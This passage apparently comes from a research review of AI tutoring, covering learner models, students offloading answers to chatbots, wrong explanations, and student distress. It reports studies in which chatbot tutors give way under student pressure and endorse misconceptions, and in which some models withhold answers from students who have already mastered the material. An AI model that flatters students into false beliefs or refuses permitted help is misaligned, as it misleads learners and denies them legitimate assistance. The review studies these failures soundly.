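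These studies suggest that general training teaches a model mathematics but not how particular students get it wrong, and that the model can learn this from the students' records. None of the studies tested the strongest models of 2026, so they are better evidence about what kind of data a tutor needs than about the limits of language models.

Language models may be more useful for spotting a right answer that rests on a misconception, which the algebra tutor's estimates cannot represent. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with a small classifier trained for this task. Gemini detected 70.5 per cent of 61 hidden misconceptions and the classifier 57.4 per cent, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Gemini also wrongly flagged 8.9 per cent of 2,221 sound responses, while the classifier flagged 0.7 per cent. At those rates, about four in five of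 Gemini's alerts would be false, compared with about one in three of the classifier's. A false alert does little harm if it leads to one more question, but a teacher who had to check every alert would probably soon ignore them.

### Adding a learner model

Many researchers now want to combine the two kinds of system. Mishra and his co-authors propose dividing the work between them because they think the two designs fundamentally conflict. A language model generates text by extrapolating from its training data, so they think false statements and varying replies are inherent in the technology. Small errors can also build up as a conversation strays from the lesson, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. They therefore want the language model to be a "thought partner" rather than an authoritative tutor.

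They show that a language model will make some errors, but so does the algebra tutor when it estimates what students know. It matters how high the error rate is for a given job, and the research they cite, from 2023 and 2024, gives very different figures for different jobs. Language models extracted the structure of a subject from textbooks with 60 to 70 per cent precision but explained computer code correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The "thought partner" role is also hard to reconcile with their point about beginners, because students have the least protection from false statements during open-ended exploration.

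Another of their proposals avoids this problem by having GIFT, a modular framework for building tutoring systems, write the model's prompts. If its learner model indicated that a student had not understood a concept, GIFT would prompt the language model for a particular kind of help. For 3x = 25, the prompt could name the mistake, supply the correct line and request one question about the difference. The language model would have far fewer opportunities to make mistakes, but the proposal was only a concept when they described it.

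Other hybrids use the language model to interpret what the student says and a simpler model to make the estimates. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) links evidence from tutoring conversations to separate estimates of the student's ability and the task's difficulty. A reviewer can again inspect these numbers, though they are only as good as the language model's interpretation of the conversation.

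*MERIT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. The system gives Gemini 2.5 Flash three annotated records of similar students and a set of rules. On ASSISTments data from 2009, it reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for deep knowledge tracing. Gemini scored 0.67 without the records and 0.70 with the records but without the rules. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the rules. One of them limits the predicted chance of success when a student who has been getting questions right meets a hard one, and people had to write it, much as they wrote the rules of the older tutors.

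Adding language information does not always improve a tutor's model of the student. In his dissertation, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026), Karbasi found that giving deep knowledge tracing information about the meaning of each skill did not reliably improve its predictions. Using the text of questions to sort them into new skill groups helped on two datasets and hurt on a third. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) treats the scores of different learner models as different kinds of signal, so designers of a hybrid system cannot simply reuse Cognitive Tutor's 0.95 threshold to decide when a student should move on.

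Even a good estimate of a student's knowledge is useless if it does not change the tutor's reply. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou, who took 75 situations from a real tutoring system and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the hint or the list of skills involved. They gave the resulting 450 versions to three language models. The replies changed detectably only when the student's wrong steps were missing. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim that its tutor receives a full learner model, even if students would get much the same replies without one.

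Few research systems connect all these steps. Of the 88 studies of LLM tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, 62 had an explicit teaching strategy, but only 20 estimated what the student knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine studies combined an estimate, a response based on it, a teaching strategy and a measure of the student or task outcome. One hybrid system was tested for five months in a high school Python course, where a separate algorithm chose the practice problems and a language model gave the help.

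## Giving students the answer

Teachers set algebra worksheets so that students learn the method by using it, not because anyone needs the answers. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, a student has to notice that the 5 must be removed from the left side, remember that subtraction does this, try it and check the result. If she copies x = 5 from a chatbot, she finishes the worksheet and her practice score rises, but she skips all of those steps. She may then do worse on a test than a classmate who struggled through the worksheet and got half of it wrong.

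Making a chatbot more accurate would not solve this problem, and clearer explanations could make it worse. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling* that a fluent explanation can make a student feel she understands a method she has never applied.

Cognitive offloading is not always harmful, because it also covers work that an exercise was not meant to teach. *What the submission does not show* (2026) cites the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, who treat offloading as neutral and often sensible because it can free working memory for other things. A student who uses a calculator to divide 8,150 by 340 in the balloon problem loses no practice in algebra, but using it in a lesson on long division would remove the practice the lesson is meant to provide. Maier and colleagues use the narrower term "answer offloading" for requests for the complete answer. A student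 who only asks how to start still has most of the work to do.

### A trial with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with closely matching problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

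The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. The other two also had laptops with a chat program built on GPT-4. In the plain version, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow her instructions carefully.

For the tutor version, teachers at the school wrote out correct solutions, common mistakes and advice on responding to those mistakes. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes their notes for a problem that asks students to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes give the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps for reaching it. They also include a mistake a student may make, thinking the slope is 2 when it is 2/3, and instructions for how the model should correct it. The researchers added general instructions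 for the model to ask for the student's own work first, give small hints and never provide the full solution.

| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 out of 100 | 32 out of 100 |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the plain chat scored about 5 points out of 100 (0.2 SD) lower on the exam than those with textbooks. The tutor version prevented this loss, but its students learned no more than the textbook group, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. A school that judged either product by practice scores would have badly overestimated it. The students also overestimated the products, since those with the plain chat did not think they had learned less and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the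 exam.

The plain chat was also often wrong. When the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly 51 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were in the reasoning and the rest were in the arithmetic. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that it harmed students by teaching them bad methods, since its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, although students could have caught many of them by checking, which suggests that students were copying answers. Their messages also suggest this, since most conversations with the plain chat included a request for the answer or simply repeated the question.

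The trial does not establish whether correct answers do the same harm, which matters because GPT-4 is long superseded and current models rarely get school mathematics wrong. On problems that the plain chat always got right, the estimated exam loss was only 3.5 points and could have been due to chance. Unlike the plain chat, the tutor version had correct solutions and withheld them from students, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

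### Experiments with more accurate help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension. Some participants could use GPT-5 until the last three problems, when they lost access without warning. The others never had access. The researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem in advance so that it would rarely give a wrong answer. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers.

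| Experiment | Solved without AI: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimated the harm. The researchers excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weaker participants with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used a pretest without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could also have been due to chance.

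In all three experiments, extra skipping could account for about half of the shortfall in solved problems. Some participants may have been able to do the work but unwilling to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a series of instant answers, working alone feels harder than it otherwise would. However, each session took about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and participants' pay did not depend on their scores. A student taking a real exam has more reason to persist. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted ChatGPT did substantially worse on assessments weeks later.

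Test scores also seemed to depend on what participants asked for. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of those with GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group later solved 65 per cent of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

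Maier and colleagues came closer to testing that directly. Their 704 participants practised fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their own skill. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for an answer and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about half. A scheme that awarded points for using less help had no detectable effect. The feedback may have improved scores partly by making people think harder, but the result shows that a designer can get people to ask for fewer answers without withholding any help.

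Access to an ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored about 7 percentage points higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Some students had broken the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cut the immediate gain from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD.

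The results most likely differ from those of the mathematics trials because the AI was not doing the work that the test measured. In those trials, a student who copied an answer skipped the calculation she would later have to do alone. Here, the tests covered the topic, and students with AI spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The few who only had it do the work for them wrote better-rated essays at first but had no advantage a week later, though there were probably fewer than ten of them, too few to support a firm conclusion.

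*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied a course in mathematical proof. Students randomly assigned earlier access to AI help earned higher homework scores but did not do significantly better on the exam. The paper recommends against using open-ended chatbots as tutors, largely because students who used the chatbot more had lower exam scores. But students with less confidence in their own ability had used it more, so some of them might have scored lower anyway.

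### When a tutor should answer directly

If a direct answer can harm one student and save another's time, a tutor needs some way to tell them apart. In April 2026, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, proposed a formal rule. They represent a subject as a graph of concepts, with arrows from each concept to the ones that depend on it. For a question q, the required set, Req(q), contains the concepts the question uses and all their prerequisites. The set s contains the concepts the student has mastered. The tutor may give a direct answer only if

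Req(q) ⊆ s

Zhao and colleagues classify a direct answer as unsafe unless the student has mastered every concept the question requires.

Suppose a student asks for the eigenvalues of the matrix A, whose rows are (4, 1) and (2, 3). An eigenvalue is a number λ for which multiplying some non-zero vector by A has the same effect as multiplying it by λ. To find the eigenvalues, she subtracts λ from each entry on the main diagonal and sets the determinant of the new matrix to zero. This gives the characteristic equation:

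(4 − λ)(3 − λ) − (1 × 2) = λ² − 7λ + 10 = 0

The solutions are λ = 2 and λ = 5. In a simplified graph, the question requires four concepts:

Req(q) = {determinants, quadratic equations, characteristic equations, eigenvalues}

If the student has mastered only determinants and quadratic equations, the tutor must not tell her the answer, 2 and 5. It should ask about a concept she hasn't mastered but whose immediate prerequisites she knows. She is ready for characteristic equations, which depend on determinants, but not for eigenvalues, which depend on characteristic equations. The tutor might ask her to subtract λ from the diagonal entries and write down the determinant.

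Another student has mastered all four concepts and is learning to diagonalise matrices, which requires finding eigenvalues. If she asks for the eigenvalues, the tutor can tell her immediately that they are 2 and 5, leaving her more time for the part she is learning. If she asked for the whole diagonalisation, the tutor would have to withhold the solution, because the required set would include diagonalisation, which she has not mastered.

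Zhao and colleagues address the objection that withholding answers frustrates students who already know the material. Their tests suggest that the objection is fair for some tutors. They paired linear-algebra questions with simulated students to make 9,087 cases, and gave general-purpose models standing instructions to tutor. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld the answer in 98 per cent of the cases where it should have, but gave it in only 39 per cent of the cases where the student had mastered everything required. The figures for GPT-5 were 91 and 100 per cent. A test that measured only how often the models withheld answers would have ranked Claude Haiku 4.5 above GPT-5.

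The quality of the reply depends on how accurately the tutor estimates what a student knows. Zhao and colleagues assume that each concept is either mastered or not, and that the tutor knows which. Cognitive Tutor counts a concept as mastered when the estimated probability that the student knows it reaches 0.95. If the estimates were independent, a student who had just reached that threshold on all four concepts would have a 0.95⁴, or 0.81, chance of knowing them all. For a question that required twenty concepts, the chance would be 0.36. The real figures would probably be higher, since students who know one concept are more likely to know related ones. The tutor could also underestimate a student who learned the material elsewhere and has no record in the system. It could ask her one quick question to check, which would annoy her less than a long series of hints.

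Withholding answers can also work badly for students who do not know the material. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. If a student needs a worked solution, the tutor could work through a different matrix and then return to hers. English standards for school products also allow some judgement, because they restrict full solutions only by default. Systems often become less strict about withholding answers when students press for them.

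### Help from outside the school's product

A school can choose a tutor that withholds answers, but its students can still open another chatbot. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in records from ALEKS, a task-specific mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 per cent among college students and 31 per cent among high school students. It fell by 9 per cent in middle school and did not change detectably in Grade 5.

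The researchers did not observe students using AI, but a second comparison makes other explanations less likely. Students also got faster at word problems relative to graph problems in unsupervised college placement tests, but not in supervised ones. If they had become better at word problems, the change should have appeared in both kinds of test.

Students also seemed to remember less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 per cent of students would previously have got a question right, about 53 per cent would after such a fall. The 25 per cent estimate comes from 6,698 answers and is imprecise, and the fall could plausibly be as small as 2 per cent or as large as 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

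Outside help can also distort a tutoring system's estimate of what a student knows. When students clicked through an algebra tutor's hints, the estimate usually stayed low, but the program counts an answer copied from a chatbot as the student's own. With the parameters in the earlier example, three copied answers would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.99, and the tutor would move the student on to harder work. A school could therefore lose the benefit of a well-tested system even if the system itself stayed the same.

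A study of students who chose their own AI tools found larger losses. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. They compared how scores changed among students who started using AI and among those who never did. After six months of use, homework scores were 18 per cent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes, down from 64, but monthly exam scores were 20 per cent lower. About four in five AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such high scores, that they were probably having AI do it. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students had only small losses.

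In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the exam loss of 1.4 SD extraordinarily large. He adds that some students may have started using AI when their parents left to find work elsewhere, and that the parents' absence could itself have lowered scores, though he expects this to explain little of the result. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging scores across subjects reduces their spread, and that the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure. Even the halved effect is more than three times the loss in the Turkish trial. Because the estimate also depends on students' reports of when they first used AI, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

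A student who copies from a chatbot has to move each question and answer between windows, but a browser agent can do that for her. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes browser agents as systems that use language models to read web pages, operate their controls and carry out tasks with several steps. It reports February 2026 tests of agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on an online survey, which Perplexity's agent completed in seven of 30 attempts. The tests did not use coursework, and the result is a poor guide to what agents will be able to do by the end of the year. But online homework platforms, like surveys, consist largely of text, boxes and buttons. An agent that can operate one could complete a whole assignment, leaving the school with a normal-looking record of practice that no student did.

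Since many students already get around school blocks, teachers may learn more by having students solve a few similar problems in class, under supervision. A student who does well at home and badly in class may have had AI do her homework, but she may also have had help from a parent or been nervous in class. *What the submission does not show* describes a similar problem in research, which has mostly inferred offloading from test scores, surveys and finished work, and rarely from watching students work.

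## Wrong explanations and agreement with mistakes

A tutor that never gives answers away can still teach a student something false. Suppose the student solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25 because she believes a number keeps its sign when it moves across the equals sign. A chatbot could get the algebra wrong too and tell her the line is correct. It could recognize that the line is wrong but misjudge the reason, and give her practice in adding 20 and 5 when her addition was fine. Or it could correct her and then, when she objects, tell her she was right. These errors have different causes, and models have not improved equally at avoiding them.

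### Wrong solutions

Wrong solutions used to be common. In the Turkish trial of 2023, GPT-4 solved only about half of the practice problems. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models from 2024 on 110 college algebra problems from an existing tutoring system, and 85.5 per cent of the final answers were right. In 150 conversations, the researchers also posed as students and asked the models to help without giving the answer. Reviewers rated 90 per cent of these conversations as good tutoring but found only 56.6 per cent free of errors. A conversation contains many more statements than a final answer, so there is more to get wrong.

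The best current models make few such mistakes, even on university work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. GPT-6 Astra solved 97 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 95 per cent. School equations are much easier than these problems. But the weakest model solved only 64.5 per cent, so it matters which model a product uses.

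Developers have worked hard to reduce this kind of error. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) that companies train their models mostly on correct mathematics and advertise the models' scores on mathematics benchmarks.

The errors that remain can do a lot of harm because beginners seldom notice them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot for introductory statistics. The 177 participants had a textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small bonus for reporting errors, yet they had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting one successfully, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent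 for those who did not. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is little help to a beginner. A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), found that shorter replies helped learners notice faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

### Wrong diagnoses

A model that can solve an equation may still misread a student's attempt at it. Lucy and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2025 on 2,030 images of students' handwritten mathematics from ASSISTments. The models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct and what was wrong with it. On the same problems, they were also 6 to 10 percentage points worse at describing what was on the page when the student had made a mistake. The gap remained after a researcher neatly redrew 336 of the images, so untidy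 handwriting was not the main reason.

The models seem to have been biased toward describing work as correct. One student drew 12 squares to stand for cups of red paint, but a model reported nine, the number in a correct solution. When the four models the researchers examined more closely misdescribed incorrect work, about a third of those descriptions matched what successful students had done. A chatbot with this tendency might read a photograph of 3x = 25 as 3x = 15 and tell the student it was correct.

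Noticing a mistake is also easier than explaining it. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models could identify which of 55 misconceptions lay behind a student's error. The best model chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time. The model that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set was the worst at identifying the misconception.

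In another experiment, they gave the tutors either the correct diagnosis or a deliberately wrong one. The simulated students later solved a new problem in 76.6 per cent of cases after the correct diagnosis and 80.8 per cent after the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not show that diagnosis is unimportant, because the tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, as models did in Borchers and Shou's experiment, or the simulated students may have recovered with almost any help. A real student who believes that numbers keep their signs would still believe it after being told to practise her addition.

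Training on students' own words seems to help models diagnose misconceptions. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on real tutoring conversations could outperform larger commercial models.

Newer models are very good at finding errors when the work is tidy. In the truss test, they identified the faulty step in at least 90 per cent of flawed solutions, but those solutions were typed, had numbered steps and contained one planted error, nearly always in the same place. Apostolakis and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound, and they did not grade the models' explanations.

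A model may recognise a mistake and still fail to correct the conclusions that depend on it. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT an organic chemistry experiment with the wrong scale. The model missed the problem and calculated which ingredient would run out first. When prompted to look again, it recognised the mistake in the units but kept its conclusion about the ingredient, which was wrong at the corrected scale. The pilot had only six conversations, too few to establish how common this failure is.

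### Retreating from a correction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes it as abandoning a correct answer in response to pushback rather than new evidence. Training on raters' preferences probably contributes, since raters tend to favour agreeable replies.

The condition about evidence is important because students are sometimes right, and a good tutor has to be able to reconsider. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test for counting a model as sycophantic whether it accepts a valid correction or gives in to pressure. Even a vague challenge can be useful. ChatGPT initially missed two of the five errors that Lavinda planted, but found both after she wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

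Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, use "pedagogical sycophancy" to describe when a tutor backs away from correcting a misconception because the student presses it to agree. Their test for this, EduFrameTrap, uses 360 misconceptions that one language model wrote and another checked, with 60 each in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science.

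Each test dialogue has four messages. The student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. The student begins tentatively ("Maybe I'm wrong, but I think"), plainly or with confidence, and then applies one of three kinds of pressure:

- In a context switch, the student defends the mistake with an advanced idea that does not belong in the lesson. One student says that x² = 9 has only the solution x = 3, and then brings up complex analysis. GPT-5.2 agreed that 3 was correct in that setting, although the lesson was ordinary algebra and −3 is also a solution.
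- Under authority pressure, the student says that her notes or exam preparation support her.
- Under social pressure, she says she is stressed or feels stupid and asks the tutor to confirm her answer.

With three levels of confidence and three kinds of pressure, each misconception yields nine dialogues, or 3,240 in all.

Replies to social pressure are the hardest to judge, because a good reply and a bad one can sound equally kind. Suppose the tutor has told the student that 3x = 25 is wrong. She answers that this is her third attempt, that she feels hopeless at maths and that surely her line is more or less correct. The tutor could reply in either of these ways.

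| Kind correction | Kind capitulation |
|---|---|
| "Three attempts is hard work, and you're right to want the 5 out of the way. But 3x can't be 25, because 25 + 5 is 30 and we need 20. What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 5?" | "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to discourage you! You saw that the 5 had to go, and that's the main idea, so yes, you've more or less got it. Now divide by 3 to find x." |

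Both replies acknowledge her effort and praise something she did understand. The correction also gives her a way to check the line herself. After the reply that agrees with her mistake, she will divide 25 by 3, and the tutor has told her that her rule about signs works.

### What EduFrameTrap found

Kasneci and Kasneci ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 2,268 dialogues reserved for the final test. The models agreed with mistakes in 14.1 per cent of 4,529 usable replies.

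| Pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Context switch | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Social | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models have equal totals in the bottom row only because the test used each kind of pressure equally often, so they may not be equally safe in a particular class. If 80 per cent of the pressure in a class of anxious beginners were social and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, GPT-5.2 would give way about 17 per cent of the time and Claude about 10 per cent. GPT-5.2 would be the better choice for an advanced class whose students often brought up things they had read elsewhere. The models also need different remedies. A supplier might tell Claude to stay at the level of the lesson, and train GPT-5.2 to comfort a student without changing its verdict.

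The student's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude gave way to context switches in 27 per cent of cases when the student had begun tentatively, compared with 12 per cent when she had stated her view plainly and 14 per cent when she was confident. In chemistry, it gave way in 22 of 42 such dialogues with tentative students. Tentative students are therefore at risk as well as assertive ones.

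These rates depend heavily on which model judged the replies. The same two models also served as automated judges, and they disagreed about 11.7 per cent of the replies. Claude flagged 634 replies as sycophantic and GPT-5.2 flagged 120, none of them its own. A test of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2 as the only judge would therefore have found no failures. GPT-5.2 also passed most of Claude's failures, so a bias towards its own replies does not fully explain the difference.

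The researchers read all 530 disputed replies themselves and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned ten. If that proportion held for all such replies, the overall sycophancy rate would be about 23 per cent rather than 14, though a sample of 98 is too small to settle the figure. However, the researchers who settled the labels had also designed the test, and some of its misconceptions are more debatable than others. One student writes in their notes that a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and even the reply that the researchers present as correct concedes that some studies support this.

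Kasneci and Kasneci caution that language models wrote the test dialogues, which may not resemble what real students say. The results cover two models, both since superseded, and cannot establish a rate for tutors in general. The study also did not measure whether the replies left anyone with a lasting misconception.

### Newer models and effects on people

The truss test gives some idea of how newer models behave, although it reverses the situation. The student's work is correct, but she insists that it is wrong and that her friends, her professor and the answer key all disagree with it. Models sometimes rejected the correct work even on problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so on only 1.6 per cent of the problems it had solved, while GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, did so on 50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, solved 92 per cent of the problems but rejected correct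 work on about a quarter of those.

The student's message is partly evidence, because a professor's disagreement would give any sensible tutor reason to reconsider. Apostolakis and colleagues also did not test how often the models rejected correct work when the student asked about it neutrally, so pressure may not explain all of the rejections. Still, the results suggest that developers can largely train this fault out of a model, and that some have not done so.

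The closest evidence of harm to learners comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 undergraduates repaired faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one designed to agree with their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. Students achieved an average of 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5 per cent with the agreeable one, which also left their wrong beliefs largely intact. Yet 71 per cent of the students said they noticed no difference between the two, so a supplier could not rely on complaints to discover the problem. The study was small, and its agreeable chatbot was sycophantic by design.

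*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also tested an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 557 adults saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. If someone guesses that the numbers go up by two, a chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 makes the guess look better without testing it. Only 5.9 per cent of those who used GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples, yet the GPT-5.1 group became more confident. A chatbot can thus strengthen a mistaken belief without saying anything false. The task took about five minutes, so this experiment also doesn't show how long such beliefs last.

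### Whether this is a safety problem

Kasneci and Kasneci discuss three possible objections to their position: that a tutor that gives in too easily is a bad product rather than an unsafe one, that existing tests of factual accuracy are enough, and that stretching the word "safety" weakens it. Kasneci and Kasneci reply that students trust tutors and rarely check what they say, so a tutor that backs down under pressure fails just when correction is most needed. They are right that accuracy tests are not enough, because a model can pass one and then abandon the same answer a message later. Whether this failure should be called a safety problem depends on how much lasting harm it does, which nobody has yet measured well. It does fall under the protection of learning, one of the three kinds of safety that matter in schools, and suppliers can test for it before release regardless of what it is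 called.

Another objection is that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's notes, and this is true of conventions. If a physics teacher tells her class to use 10 rather than 9.8 for the acceleration due to gravity, students who follow a chatbot that uses 9.8 will lose marks. But no convention makes 3x = 25 follow from 3x + 5 = 20. If a student says her notes support it, she may have copied them wrongly, and the tutor could ask to see the page.

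The last objection is that blunt correction can discourage students, and research shows that feedback sometimes lowers performance. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this. They count a reply as sycophantic only if, after the student has pressed for agreement, it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that the tutor ought to correct. A reply can therefore be warm, cautious or deferential without being sycophantic. Corrections also need not be harsh or elaborate to be useful. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), which compares several kinds of feedback, cites evidence that students learn from practice, mistakes and even simple corrections.

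### Tutors with a fixed answer key

An algebra tutor with prewritten hints does not change its answer when a student disagrees. If she enters 3x = 25 ten times, the program will mark it wrong each time. She has no way to mention her notes or say that she feels stupid. The program therefore cannot show pedagogical sycophancy, but it also cannot comfort her or take into account any good reason she has to disagree.

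Traditional tutors give wrong feedback when the people who wrote their rules and answers made mistakes. Gupta and colleagues write that these tutors provide "100% accurate support", but their test took the tutor's answers as correct. If an author enters x = 6 as the solution to 3x + 5 = 20, the program will mark the correct answer, 5, as wrong for every student who enters it. It will also lower its estimate of each student's skill, from 0.30 to 0.19 with the parameters used earlier. A good chatbot would tell the student that 5 is correct.

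A mistake in an answer key is at least easy to find. If thirty students in a class get the same problem wrong, including the best ones, a teacher will probably look at it, and the publisher can correct it for everyone at once. When a chatbot gives in and agrees with one student's mistake, her classmates may get the right explanation, so her teacher has no pattern to notice.

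## Personal conversations, harmful content and student data

If a student types "i want to disappear" into an algebra tutor's answer box, the program marks it wrong, as it would any other incorrect answer. A chatbot can respond to what she means. It can also answer a question about drugs, chat with her all evening, or accept a photograph of her worksheet that also shows a classmate. These exchanges carry different risks, and all of them leave a copy of her words on someone else's computer.

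### How many students confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many students turn to AI for emotional support range from about 3 per cent to more than half, largely because researchers asked about different things. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3 per cent of adolescents in an English survey had used chatbots for mental health support, generally in addition to other help. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) found that more than half of American middle and high school students use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. That wording includes everyday uses that few people would call mental health support, such as that of a 17-year-old in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), who asks a chatbot to help order her tasks when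 she has too many.

Other surveys give figures in between. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 42 per cent of American students said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the previous school year. Counting friends inflates the figure, since several students may have had the same friend in mind. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) found that a quarter of 2,020 students there had used AI this way themselves within six months, including more than a third of those with very low wellbeing.

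The Jed Foundation also found that students who use AI when distressed report more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its head of research told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens students' mental health or whether distressed students are more likely to seek it out. Both may be true. Trials offer little help in settling this. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a research review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that causal studies had barely examined emotional and social development.

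Students' personal conversations with AI are partly a matter for schools. Of the students who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31 per cent told Laird and colleagues that they use a device, tool or program from their school to do so. That figure includes students who use ordinary chatbots on school laptops, so the share who confide in a school's own tutor is probably smaller.

### Distress over a long conversation

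Suppose the student stuck on 3x + 5 = 20 writes "i dont get it", then "didnt sleep again", and half an hour later "wont matter soon anyway". None mentions suicide, so a filter that scores each message separately may pass all three, and a model instructed to teach algebra may reply only to the algebra.

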